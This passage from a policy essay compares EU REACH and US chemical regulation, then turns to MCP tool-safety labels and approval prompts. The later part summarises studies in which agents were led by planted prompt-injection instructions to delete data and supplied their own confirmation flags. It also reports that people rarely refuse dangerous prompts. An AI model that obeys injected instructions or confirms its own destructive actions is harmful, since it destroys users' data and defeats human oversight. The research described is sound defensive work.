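The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) gives a more negative overall picture, with 35 percent of firms saying they thought REACH had harmed their capacity to innovate, 11 percent that it had helped and 54 percent that it had no notable effect. These answers come from the 2015 study, so they don't independently confirm its findings.

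Companies know how their chemists spend their time, but they can't judge as easily what those chemists would have invented under another law. They also have an interest in complaining about a law that is expensive for them. A survey of existing firms also misses people who never started a company because of the cost of registration, which could make the damage look smaller than it was.

The critique by John Graham's group at Indiana University relies partly on interviews too. Graham, Adam Abelkop, Agnes Botos and Lois Wise reviewed data on REACH and spoke to manufacturers, importers and experts, but interviews can't show how many new chemicals the procedure prevented. The university's announcement, *Report examines what US can learn from EU chemicals law* (2012), quotes Graham as calling parts of the law promising and others "overly burdensome and complicated". The group proposed that Europe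 and the United States accept each other's registration dossiers, which seems sensible because it would cut the cost of proof without reducing the amount.

### What happened to output

Ghisetti and Quatraro (2015), in *Regulatory push-pull effects on innovation*, studied patents instead of opinions. They took 288 firms in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Spain that had registered chemicals with food uses, and matched them to 895,123 patent applications from 1990 to 2011. They compared each firm's average number of applications in the years before and after REACH, using first 2007 and then 2008 as the dividing line.

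The firms applied for fewer patents after REACH. However, European chemical patents had been falling since 2000, seven years before the law took effect. Once Ghisetti and Quatraro removed this trend, they found no significant change in total patents, chemical patents or green technology patents.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse or boom, but it can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. REACH covered every chemical company in Europe, so there was no comparable group of European firms outside the law. The financial crisis began at almost the same time. Some companies may have changed their research before 2007 because they saw the law coming, and others could wait until 2018 to register. Patents also measure inventions, many of which never become products.

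Registrations are a closer measure of new products. Companies had registered almost 1,500 new substances under REACH by about 2016, according to the European Commission. That is 160 to 190 a year, depending on the dates used, compared with about 150 under the old rules. The new figure leaves out most chemicals below a tonne, whereas the old one included everything from 10 kilograms up. New chemicals with larger sales therefore seem to have become more common. However, the EU had also gained 13 member states, and some "new" registrations may be for old chemicals whose sellers missed the pre-registration deadline.

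Use of the research exemption also grew, but mostly among big companies. Large firms made 82 percent of the notifications from 2008 to 2014, and small and micro firms together made about 4 percent. By 2018 about a fifth of all notifications had led to a registration. That may not be a poor result, since many research projects fail and others were still running.

Companies also took old chemicals off the market. In the 2015 study, 31 percent of online respondents had experienced a withdrawal connected with the 2013 deadline. Most of the chemicals dropped had low sales or low value, or were near the end of their commercial life, though companies dropped some because of their hazards. A fixed cost for data drives out the least profitable chemicals first, and these are not necessarily the most dangerous. Makers of textile and leather dyes, many of them small firms with long lists of low-volume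 products, were especially worried.

Nobody has a good count of the substances that disappeared. In 2001 the Commission estimated that about 30,000 existing substances were on sale above a tonne, and by the 2018 deadline companies had registered about 21,500 substances, including new ones. The difference of 8,500 is not a count of withdrawals, because the first figure was a rough estimate and, as Ghisetti and Quatraro note, some producers cut their volumes to stay below the threshold. The 2018 review found no evidence of serious harm across the EU from chemicals becoming unavailable, though a company that lost a dye it needed could still have been harmed.

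A withdrawal can also prompt research. Of the 129 firms in the telephone survey whose supplier had withdrawn a substance, half looked for an alternative through their own research and a quarter changed their manufacturing process. Many bought something else that the supplier already sold. Replacing one old chemical with another may protect workers, but it doesn't add a new chemical to the market.

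### Does precaution kill innovation, or steer it?

The best support for the claim that precaution kills innovation comes from before 2007. Companies introduced far fewer new chemicals in Europe than in the United States, and even the Commission partly blamed its own rules. But those rules were strict only for new chemicals. After REACH extended testing to old chemicals and raised the threshold for new ones, registrations of new substances did not fall. The two changes came together, so their effects can't be separated. A fairer conclusion is that expensive tests discourage small new products, especially when established rivals are exempt.

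The opposite claim, that regulation drives safer innovation, also has some support. REACH has a public "candidate list" of substances of very high concern, for which companies may later need authorization. Of 319 firms in the telephone survey that made or used a listed substance, 30 percent started looking for alternative formulations and 9 percent tried to develop new substances. Some interviewees said the list had sped up research they were already doing. Others said customers demanded a replacement because of a chemical's legal status, without comparing the hazards, and a substitute can turn out to be just as harmful.

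The 2018 review found a general move away from hazardous substances but little clear evidence that chemical laws stimulate fundamentally new technologies. Workplace safety rules and consumer demand also pushed companies away from these substances, so the shift can't all be attributed to REACH. The companies often refused to call such changes innovation. They saw a reformulated ink that sold no better than the old one as a compliance cost, even if it was safer for the printer who used it.

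Europe's old split between existing and new chemicals is more informative than either claim for deciding where the burden of proof should fall. A company could sell thousands of tonnes of an untested solvent while its competitor needed test results to sell 10 kilograms of a new one. The rules exempted chemicals based on their age, which removed the main reason to study them. The exemption therefore protected the substances that people understood least, even against new ones that might have been safer.

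## Exposure and harm under the two chemical laws

Europe's default brought out far more safety data than America's. It is harder to tell whether anyone is healthier as a result. Suppose a solvent causes 200 of the 100,000 new cancers in a country each year, the cancers take thirty years to develop, and a new rule halves people's exposure. The rule will eventually prevent 100 cancers a year, or 0.1 percent of the total. Changes in smoking, diet and screening will alter the total by much more over those thirty years, so nobody could see the rule's effect in the cancer statistics.

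Exposure changes sooner than disease does. Researchers can track it through biomonitoring, or testing blood or urine for a chemical or its breakdown products. But *Addressing Environmental Contamination Through Market Regulations* (Rosenbluth and Smith, 2016) points out that finding a chemical in someone's body doesn't show that it is doing harm. The same chemical may also reach a person through food, cosmetics, toys and dust, and a different law may cover each source.

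As in the patent study, there is no good comparison group, because REACH applied to the whole EU at once. Tranfo, Caporossi and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Trends of Urinary Phthalate Concentrations in Two Populations*, tested the urine of 157 volunteers in 2011 and 171 in 2016 for phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. Between those years, REACH began requiring authorization for some phthalates. A difference between the two groups could come from REACH, from another law or from who happened to volunteer. Americans aren't an untreated group, because a company that reformulates a product for Europe may also sell the new version in the United States.

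### Authorization and restriction

Registering a chemical doesn't by itself reduce exposure to it. REACH has two ways to do that, and they put the burden of persuasion on different parties.

Once a substance is on the EU's authorization list and its deadline has passed, a company may use it only with permission. The company can get permission by showing that it adequately controls the risk. Otherwise it must show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. According to *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation*, by the environmental law group ClientEarth, companies do not adequately control the risk in the great majority of uses, so most applications depend on the argument about benefits. ECHA has ten months to draft its opinion on an application, and the European Commission then decides.

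Under the restriction procedure, substances are allowed by default. To restrict one, an EU country, or ECHA at the Commission's request, has to show that companies are not adequately controlling a risk and that the risk needs EU-wide action. Two ECHA committees, one on risk and one on economics, then give opinions, and the Commission decides together with the member states. For consumer products that contain substances known or presumed to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, the Commission can use a shorter procedure that skips the committees, as it did to restrict 33 substances in clothing and shoes.

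The full procedure can take years. In 2014, the European Commission ended a first attempt to restrict four phthalates. ECHA and Denmark had to prepare a new proposal in 2016, which succeeded. EEB (2023), a network of environmental groups, complains that the committees add exemptions to satisfy industry, often without evidence. Preparing a single proposal costs ECHA about €300,000 in staff time.

By the end of 2020, authorities had made 36 restriction proposals, and the Commission had adopted 20 and rejected two, according to ECHA's *Costs and benefits of REACH restrictions proposed between 2016-2020* (2021). The Commission has adopted another 11 since 2022, and six more were in the final stages in July 2026 (EU Chemicals Platform, *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries*, 2026).

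Authorization seems to have changed companies' behavior a good deal. According to SpecChemOnline's article *ECHA*, an ECHA study of 2010 to 2020 covered 54 substances on the list. Companies had stopped using about half, and the volume of the rest had fallen by 97 percent. Doyle (2025) reports in *Authorisation and Restrictions* that nobody had applied to keep using 27 of the 59 substances then on the list. Some of these may have been nearly obsolete before the EU listed them, but a 97 percent drop is too large to dismiss.

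However, less use in Europe doesn't always mean less exposure, because authorization doesn't cover imported articles. A European factory may need permission to put a listed phthalate in vinyl flooring, while a foreign one can ship finished flooring that contains it. Eurofins' *Chemicals* (2026) explains that European manufacturers had already stopped using 2,4-dinitrotoluene, a carcinogen, but imported articles could still contain it. The Commission therefore had to restrict it in articles in April 2026.

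A company applying to keep using a chemical knows better than anyone how many jobs depend on it, but the company also has a stake in the answer, so ECHA has to check it. *Lost at SEA*, a critique by the campaign group ChemSec, reports that ECHA reviewed its first 100 opinions and found that applicants had overestimated the benefits of continued use in 75 percent of cases.

### What ECHA's totals include

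ECHA estimates that REACH restrictions cost €1.76 billion a year. It could put a money value on the benefits of only 12 of the 33 restrictions it analyzed. Those 12 cost €460 million a year and bring benefits of €2.1 billion, more than four times as much. These are some of them:

| Restriction | Yearly cost (€ million) | Yearly benefit (€ million) | What the benefit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin allergens in textiles and leather | 23.8 | 708 | Skin allergies |
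| Diisocyanates at work | 114 | 369.4 | More than 3,000 cases of asthma |
| Methanol in windshield fluid | 40.4 | 323 | 82 deaths among people who drink it instead of alcohol |
| Four phthalates | 17.6 | 235 | Infertility and genital malformations in males |
| Lead shot over wetlands | 44 | 105 | Deaths of 700,000 waterfowl |
| Lead in consumer articles | 26.9 | Over 26.9 | IQ points that small children would lose |
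| Dimethylformamide, a solvent | 79 | 2.3 | Liver damage |

These figures are mostly forecasts that officials made while deciding whether to act. Nobody checked afterward whether 82 deaths had been prevented. The largest benefit comes from the textile restriction, which the Commission had not adopted when ECHA added up the total. Without it, the remaining benefits are still about 3.3 times the costs.

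The estimates are also very uncertain. For the textile rule, ECHA used a cautious estimate of 4,500 to 18,000 new allergies prevented a year, a tenth of the number in the main analysis. For the phthalates, the estimated savings from the three health effects total between €12 million and €556 million a year, so at the bottom of that range the restriction would cost more than it saves. For lead in consumer articles, officials worked out how many IQ points the rule would have to save to cover its cost and then entered the cost as the minimum benefit. The €2.1 billion that ECHA calls "health benefits" also includes €105 million for waterfowl.

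Some of these choices make the benefits look too small. The main concern about dimethylformamide is harm to reproduction. ECHA couldn't put a monetary value on that harm, so the comparison of €79 million with €2.3 million leaves it out.

The restriction on microplastics accounts for €955 million, more than half of the total cost. ECHA measured its benefits in tonnes, and for restrictions of this kind it reports an average cost of about €12 per kilogram of pollution prevented. But 53,000 of the 95,000 tonnes prevented each year are calcium cyanamide, a fertilizer that is fairly cheap to give up. Excluding calcium cyanamide, the average rises to about €27. Even that average has little meaning, because a kilogram of plastic glitter counts the same as a kilogram of mercury.

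The case for particular restrictions is good, but stronger for some than for others. A ban on methanol in windshield fluid would probably pass any reasonable test. The case for restricting the four phthalates depends on how much of the damage to male fertility comes from them, which nobody knows precisely.

### Phthalates on two continents

Phthalates are among the better chemicals for comparing exposure because many countries have tested for them. The body also clears them quickly, so a urine sample shows recent exposure. *Exposure to Phthalates in European Children, Adolescents and Adults since 2005* combines 29 studies from 2005 to 2019. Exposure to DEHP, the best-known phthalate, and three others fell markedly in northern and western Europe and less in the east.

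*Time-trends in human urinary concentrations of phthalates and substitutes DEHT and DINCH*, which draws on 123 studies worldwide, found that breakdown products of DEHP also decreased in the United States and Canada between 2009 and 2019. The two reviews used different studies and methods, so they can't show on which continent levels fell faster.

REACH can account for only part of the European decline. *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data to Bisphenols, Phthalates, DINCH* gives the dates. The EU first banned certain phthalates in toys in 1999 and made the ban permanent in 2005, two years before REACH took effect. Separate rules kept some of them out of cosmetics. REACH's authorization requirement for four phthalates did not apply until 2015, and its restriction on articles came later.

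There is even less reason to credit TSCA with the American decline. Congress banned several phthalates in children's products in 2008 through a consumer safety law. Manufacturers were already replacing older phthalates during the decade covered by *Temporal Trends in Phthalate Exposures* (Zota, Calafat and Woodruff, 2014), which used urine tests from 11,071 Americans. Public concern, bans on particular products and pressure from retailers can reduce exposure even when the main chemical law does very little.

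Two breakdown products of DEHP increased in Chinese children over the same decade, which makes it less likely that the decline was just a worldwide change in how companies make plastic. This suggests that rules or consumer pressure mattered in Europe and North America, but it doesn't show that Europe's default worked better than America's.

A fall in one phthalate can also hide a rise in the chemicals that replace it. Exposure to two replacements, DEHT and DINCH, rose markedly in the United States. That would be good news if the replacements are much safer, but a urine test for DEHP can't show whether they are.

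### The Elk River spill

On January 9, 2014, a liquid for washing coal leaked from a storage tank into the Elk River in West Virginia, just upstream of the intake for a water system that served about 300,000 people. The liquid was mostly a chemical called MCHM. State officials asked the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) how much MCHM people could safely drink.

The CDC had almost no data on the chemical's toxicity. The manufacturer's safety sheet gave little more than the dose that killed half of the rats in a test, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2016), which investigates chemical accidents. That dose shows roughly how much would be disastrous, but a parent can't use it to judge whether a child can safely drink the water for a week.

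The manufacturer, Eastman, released seven unpublished studies on the evening of January 10, which allowed the CDC to calculate a limit. In rats, a daily dose of 100 milligrams of MCHM per kilogram of body weight had no observed effect. The CDC divided this dose by a combined safety factor of about 1,000 because people may be more sensitive than rats, some people are more sensitive than others, and the evidence was weak. The result was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. A 10-kilogram child who drinks a liter of water a day reaches this dose if the water contains 1 milligram of MCHM per liter, or 1 part per million.

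On the first evening, the treated water contained 4.6 parts per million of MCHM. Residents went without tap water for up to nine days and got confusing advice. The water company began lifting its do-not-use order on January 13, but two days later officials told pregnant women to drink bottled water until tests could no longer detect MCHM. Nobody had studied the chemical's effects on pregnancy. On January 21, after all the restrictions had ended, the tank's owner disclosed that a second product had leaked.

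Advocates of a stricter law saw the spill as proof that they were right. Denison and McPartland (2014), in *Failed TSCA collides with the real world in West Virginia chemical spill*, wrote that nothing could better illustrate the law's "epic failure". They had a point about the missing information. REACH would normally have put summaries of studies like Eastman's online before the spill, and it would also have required a company selling more than 100 tonnes a year to address effects on pregnancy.

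It is less clear that the missing data made anyone ill. The National Toxicology Program, a federal testing program, studied the chemicals for a year, and NTP (2016) supported the CDC's limit. MCHM reduced the weight of rat fetuses at 200 milligrams per kilogram a day, but even at 4.6 parts per million, the child in the CDC's calculation would have taken in less than half a milligram per kilogram a day. EDF (2016), published by the group that employed Denison and McPartland, acknowledged that the public and officials "appear to have gotten lucky".

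State and federal officials reviewed the records of 369 people who went to emergency rooms after contact with the water, most often with nausea, rashes or vomiting. They couldn't confirm that MCHM was the cause, because colds and flu produce similar symptoms. In September 2016 an investigator told the Associated Press (2016) that no long-term effects had been reported, but that little was known about them.

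The MCHM leaked through two holes in a corroded tank floor, and the CSB found no record of anyone inspecting the inside of the tank. The toxicity data in a dossier would not have stopped the leak, and a rule on tank inspections would have done more to prevent it. The data would have helped officials in the first few days, when they had to tell 300,000 people what to do.

### From BPA to BPS

Shop receipts are often printed on thermal paper, which darkens when heated. About 80 percent of the thermal paper in the EU in 2012 contained bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical that can interfere with hormones, according to *Occurrence and human exposure assessment of bisphenol analogues in various paper products*. Cashiers handle receipts all day, and France proposed a restriction mainly to protect their unborn children.

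ECHA's economic committee doubted that the limit was worthwhile. It expected costs of €43 million to €151 million a year and thought that manufacturers would probably switch to bisphenol S (BPS), a closely related chemical that may cause similar harm. It also noted that the cost would be small for each business, while pregnant cashiers bore most of the risk. The Commission decided that the risk to workers was unacceptable, and the limit took effect in January 2020.

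The committee's prediction about BPS seems to have been right. An ECHA survey, described in *Human Biomonitoring Guidance Values (HBM-GVs) for Bisphenol S*, found no marked increase in the use of BPS in thermal paper from 2014 to 2016. As the limit on BPA approached and took effect, ECHA found clear signs of a switch to BPS and recommended that the Commission consider restricting BPS too. *Dermal Exposure to Bisphenols and Their Analogs*, a review from November 2026, concludes that replacing BPA in receipts changed the mixture on people's hands without necessarily reducing exposure or the reasons for concern. BPS passes through the skin less easily than BPA, so the switch may still have helped a little.

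Bad substitutions also happen without a cautious law. *Bisphenol A, S or F mother’s dermal impregnation impairs offspring immune responses* cites tests of 616 urine samples in which BPS became more common among American adults between 2000 and 2014. This rise came before Europe's limit, and TSCA did not ban BPA in receipts. An EPA partnership had compared 19 alternatives to BPA and found none that was clearly best, Konkel (2013) reports in *Thermal Reaction*. Any policy that makes one chemical unpopular can push companies toward a less-studied relative.

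Later science could also change the verdict on the restriction. In 2023 Europe's food safety agency cut the daily intake of BPA it considers safe by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms (*Biomonitoring of bisphenol A, S, and F in urine samples from children*). For a 60-kilogram cashier, the daily limit fell from 240,000 nanograms to 12. One Korean estimate put the highest intake from handling receipts at work at about 45,000 nanograms a day, less than a fifth of the old limit but more than 3,700 times the new one. The comparison is rough because the limit is for food, while BPA from receipts enters through the skin. Still, if the new limit is right, the committee may have greatly underestimated the benefit of removing BPA.

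Regulators can avoid some bad substitutions by restricting a family of chemicals together. After the EU banned PFOA, the chemical in the Inhance case, companies often replaced it with PFHxA, a member of the same family, and the Commission had to restrict many uses of PFHxA in 2024. By contrast, ECHA counted the cost of restricting six other members of the family as zero, because no European company was known to make or intentionally use them. A group restriction costs least before companies build factories around the substitute, though it may also block a harmless member of the family.

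### How much credit the default deserves

There is strong evidence that Europe's default produced more data, and reasonable evidence that particular restrictions reduced exposure or will prevent harm. The evidence that the default itself made people safer is much weaker. Europe could restrict chemicals long before REACH, under a 1976 directive that REACH replaced in 2009, and officials didn't need a registration dossier to learn that drinking methanol can blind or kill people.

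Defenders of REACH can reply that this is the wrong kind of proof to ask for. Chemical harm is often slow and hard to trace, which is why the law adopted a cautious default. If the default worked, it prevented illnesses, but nobody can identify the people it protected. Refusing to credit the default until someone measures the prevented illnesses would repeat the problem with EPA's old test rules by demanding evidence that is hard to get. Registration data may also have helped authorities choose what to restrict, or persuaded companies to drop a chemical before anyone proposed restricting it.

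This is a good argument against calling REACH a failure. It also suggests that the default would not have to achieve much to be worthwhile. Excluding the textile rule, the restrictions with monetized benefits produce about €1 billion a year more in benefits than they cost. If registration data were responsible for a quarter of that, registration would recover its cost of €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion in about ten years. But nobody has measured the share, and if it were 2 percent, recovering the cost would take more than a century.

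## MCP tool labels: a cautious rule that most software ignores

Selling a chemical in the EU without the registration it needs is illegal. MCP also has a cautious default: under its specification, host applications should assume the worst about a tool with no labels. That rule is close to default-deny, but developers face no penalty for ignoring it and most do, so the software people install mostly follows default-allow.

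### What a missing label means

Each of MCP's four labels has a default value that applies when the tool's author leaves it out.

| Label | What the host should assume if it is missing | What the host can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool can change things | Skip the approval prompt if the tool only reads |
| Destructive | The changes may destroy something | Show a warning before running the tool |
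| Safe to repeat | A second call may do further harm | Retry a failed call if repeating is harmless |
| Open to outside systems | The tool exchanges data with outsiders | Treat what comes back with suspicion |

If a stranger publishes `delete_file` without labels, a host that follows the rule will treat it as a tool that may destroy data. The host will treat an unlabeled weather tool the same way, although its author could fix that by setting one field. The rule is an information-forcing default, but it only gives authors a reason to add labels if hosts actually treat unlabeled tools worse.

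The specification is less firm about what a host must do next. Model Context Protocol (2026) states that there "SHOULD" always be a human who can deny a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, while requirements use "MUST". The specification also lets each host design any approval step.

### What an untrusted label is worth

MCP's designers disagreed about whether labels were worth having. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use a label it knew might be false. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that hosts should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even a tool's display title. They settled on a compromise in which every label is a hint, hosts should distrust hints unless they trust the server, and each host decides how much weight to give them. Under a stricter rule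 in the documentation for one official development kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, developers should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from untrusted servers.

A dishonest author has a reason to mark `delete_file` read-only but no reason to mark it destructive, so a host could safely believe a stranger's warning. But that warning is nearly useless, because under the cautious default the host should already assume that an unlabeled tool is destructive. Only reassuring labels would change a cautious host's behavior, and a stranger may have faked those.

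Labels are still useful when the tool's author is honest and the danger comes from the model. If a model misreads a request and calls `delete_file`, an accurate label can trigger a confirmation prompt before the file is deleted. A company that runs its own tool servers can also trust its own labels. However, the blog reports that most hosts treat any installed server as trusted, whether it comes from an employer or a stranger.

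Several groups have proposed more labels, including some meant to show when a combination of tools becomes risky. Jonathan Hefner, who helps maintain the protocol, objected to an early draft of one proposal because he couldn't tell how the new labels would change a host's behavior. The same objection applies to much of the existing set. According to the blog, no host lets users filter tools by label or shows the labels in its approval prompts. A working group on labels still lists how labels relate to trust and human approval as an open question (Model Context Protocol).

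### How many tools have labels

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the registry's locally run packages in one popular format and tried to start each of them once, but only 195 ran. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8 percent had no labels, compared with 41.5 percent in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers. Of the 194 servers that offered tools, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had labels on none. Labeling therefore seems to depend more on the author's habits or software than on how dangerous a particular tool is.

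Remote servers, which run on someone else's computer, look better partly because of one publisher. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from 4,838 remote servers and found that 26 percent of the tools had no labels. One publisher accounted for 45 percent of the tools and had filled in all four labels on every one. Without that publisher, the unlabeled share was 47.2 percent.

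Many of the labels carried little information. About 66 percent of tools had a value for "destructive", but most of those were also marked read-only, which makes the destructive label irrelevant. Only 12.9 percent had a destructive label that mattered, and 3.1 percent of all tools were marked as destructive.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found labels on 325 of 1,856 tools, or about 18 percent, the lowest of the three counts. The three samples cover different kinds of servers, so their results need not agree. For a registry that isn't dominated by one publisher, a reasonable guess is that roughly half of the tools have no labels.

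A REACH dossier can cost a small company tens of thousands of euros, but filling in four fields takes minutes, so the effort required is a poor explanation for the missing labels. The default has not kept people from publishing tools either. By Afsar's count, the registry grew from 16,548 servers to 24,135 in 39 days during the summer of 2026.

A host could write the missing labels itself. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model infer what tools do from their names, descriptions and input formats. On 100 tools the model had not seen before, its main label matched that of human reviewers 90 percent of the time. But when Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the model's labels let through 14 percent of the tools that the ban should have stopped. This method could fill in labels that a tool's author left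 out, but a dishonest author could write a false description as easily as a false label, and Yan did not test descriptions written to mislead.

### Who asks before a tool deletes something

Either the host or the server can give a person the chance to stop a deletion. The host can show an approval prompt before it forwards the call, and the server can send its own question for the host to display, which MCP calls elicitation. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of both hosts and servers.

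The server-side sample was 1,000 of the 17,554 eligible code repositories in the official registry, made up of the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random. A program found 16,711 tools in them and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, using signs such as the word "delete" or "send" in the name. Two language models from different companies then read the code of 366 flagged tools and separately judged whether each tool could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, and what confirmation it required. A third model settled their disagreements, leaving 269 destructive tools.

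Language models classified the data, which is a fair worry, but they did well when checked. Two people labeled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on the type of confirmation in 58 cases, and on whether a tool was destructive in 51 of the 56 cases where they felt sure. In the other five, the models had counted something harmless or reversible, such as renaming a project, as destructive. Yao and colleagues also edited the code of 20 tools so that they knew the right answer, left four unchanged, and wrote 30 artificial servers. Both models classified all of these correctly.

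The program that flagged tools was much less reliable. It missed 83 percent of the destructive tools in 40 repositories that the researchers examined more fully. They added the missed tools to their estimates, which is one reason the margins are wide. They estimate that 90 percent of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation, with a range of 82 to 95 percent.

| What the server requires before a destructive action | Share of destructive tools |
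|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| Nothing, but the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
| A confirmation that the model can give itself | 8.9% |
| A person's answer, unless the host can't show the question | 0.2% |
| A person's answer in every case | 0.5% |

The third type sounds safer than it is. A `delete_file` tool might run only if the call includes the setting `confirm=true`, but the model that left the setting out can add it and call again.

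Even servers that ask a person for confirmation can often proceed without it. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default ask the user before doing something destructive. If the host can't display the question, 100 of them accept the model's own confirmation, 30 go ahead without any, and only 38 refuse. According to its instructions, one server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation because hosts already check destructive calls.

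Most hosts don't follow this rule. Yao and colleagues chose 41 popular open-source hosts, comprising 25 applications and 16 development kits for building applications. They had an AI coding agent trace how each host handles an ordinary tool call by default. A second agent independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each. Thirty-two hosts had no approval step, including 16 applications and all 16 development kits. Seven, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, showed a prompt before ordinary calls. One used a language model to decide, and one, Codex CLI, used the labels. In the other 39 hosts, marking a tool destructive didn't change whether anyone was asked for approval.

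The makers of development kits have a partial excuse because 12 of the 16 kits let programmers add an approval step, though programmers first have to know that the step is missing.

A larger survey, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), found similar results. It used a language model to classify 1,723 applications on GitHub and found an approval step in 37.2 percent. About 77 percent offered some protection by letting users switch servers or tools on and off in advance, but 20 percent had neither control. In a manual check of 30 applications, 96.5 percent of the model's answers were right. The survey counted approval steps anywhere in the code, while Yao and colleagues looked at default behavior, so the two figures measure slightly different things.

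Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each host. In 60.7 percent of the pairs with the 25 applications, the tool would run without enforced approval. Including the development kits raised the figure to 74.9 percent. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, to the original 25 instead lowered it to 47.5 percent. Each pair counts equally, however widely the application is used, so the figures don't measure what share of real deletions happen without approval.

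The researchers also ran live tests of prompt injection on five inexpensive models and four development kits. In these attacks, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. One model never made the deletion the attacker wanted, but the other four made it in 479 of 960 runs. When the server only labeled the tool as destructive, all 180 attempts to delete the data succeeded. When it required a confirmation setting, the models often supplied it themselves, even if the planted instructions hadn't mentioned it. More capable models may resist such attacks better, but the tests show that little prevents the deletion once a model has been fooled.

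### What following the rule would cost

Yao and colleagues calculated what would change if all the hosts or servers behaved differently. These are their results for the 25 applications.

| Rule | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that refuse because the host can't show the question | Harmless tools that trigger a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
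| Every host displays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The third row is roughly MCP's written default, applied consistently. It closes most of the gap without any work by tool authors, but users would see many more prompts for harmless tools. The fourth row is the strictest, but it would stop many tools from working. Some would reject a call even after the user had approved it in the host's own prompt, because the server can't see that approval.

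Is the third rule worth its price? Suppose that 1 call in 100 is destructive. In every 100 calls, the rule adds 99 × (0.826 − 0.325), or about 50, needless prompts. It also puts another 0.607 − 0.054, or 0.553, destructive calls in front of a person. The ratio is

99 × 0.501 / 0.553 ≈ 90.

The rule is therefore worthwhile if prompting before a destructive call prevents more harm, on average, than about 90 needless prompts cause. This estimate assumes that shares of pairs match shares of calls, which could be badly wrong if people mostly use well-labeled tools. The figure for harmless tools is also based only on those that looked destructive enough for the program to flag. If only 1 call in 1,000 is destructive, the number of needless prompts rises to about 900.

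When Yan had people approve or refuse 18 simulated actions, they spent about 8 seconds on each. At that speed, 90 prompts take 12 minutes. But most destructive calls are ones the user wanted. If 1 in 20 is a mistake or an attack, and people catch all of those, the rule is worthwhile only if each one would do harm equivalent to at least four hours of someone's time. Losing a company's customer database would easily do that much harm and losing a few old downloads would not, so a host could reasonably prompt in the first setting and not in the second.

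The rule would also change how authors label their tools. The remaining 5.4 percent are destructive tools labeled read-only or non-destructive, perhaps by mistake. A dishonest author gains little from such a label today because so few hosts look at it, but would gain much more if every host skipped the prompt for tools labeled safe. Honest authors would also have a better reason to add labels, which would reduce the needless prompts. Directories that require labels could encourage this, but somebody would still have to check whether the labels were true.

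### Whether people read the prompts

The four-hour figure assumes that a person shown a bad request will refuse it. Anthropic, which introduced MCP, has tested this with its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks while the agent asked for permission to run commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

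If people catch 13.6 percent of bad calls, the four hours become about 29. The rule also makes this problem worse, because a user could reach the fiftieth prompt after about 60 calls instead of about 150.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was about to replace most of those prompts with an automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Both are good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but 13.6 percent is so low that people could be several times as careful with their own files and still miss many dangerous commands.

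Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This alone proves little, since most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, which is more informative. Plans may simply be easier to disagree with, but people evidently do object when they understand what they are approving.

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote, the share was 61 percent. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70 percent versus 43 percent). This difference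 remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Warning people about the danger may therefore not make them review actions more carefully.

The wording of prompts is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file. The study links 31 of the reports to uninformative prompts and 80 to users who had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

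The 113 participants in Yan's experiment, who had no software background, did much better. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of these 7. The prompts used plain language, and bad requests were common enough to keep people alert. In a real session, a user may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

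Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In the first, a model allowed 8 of the actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 unwanted ones. Participants blocked about 54 percent of the unwanted actions, so seeing fewer prompts did not make them noticeably more careful, at least in a session this short. In the second, participants set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask me" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved most of the assistant's requests.

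### Classifiers in place of prompts

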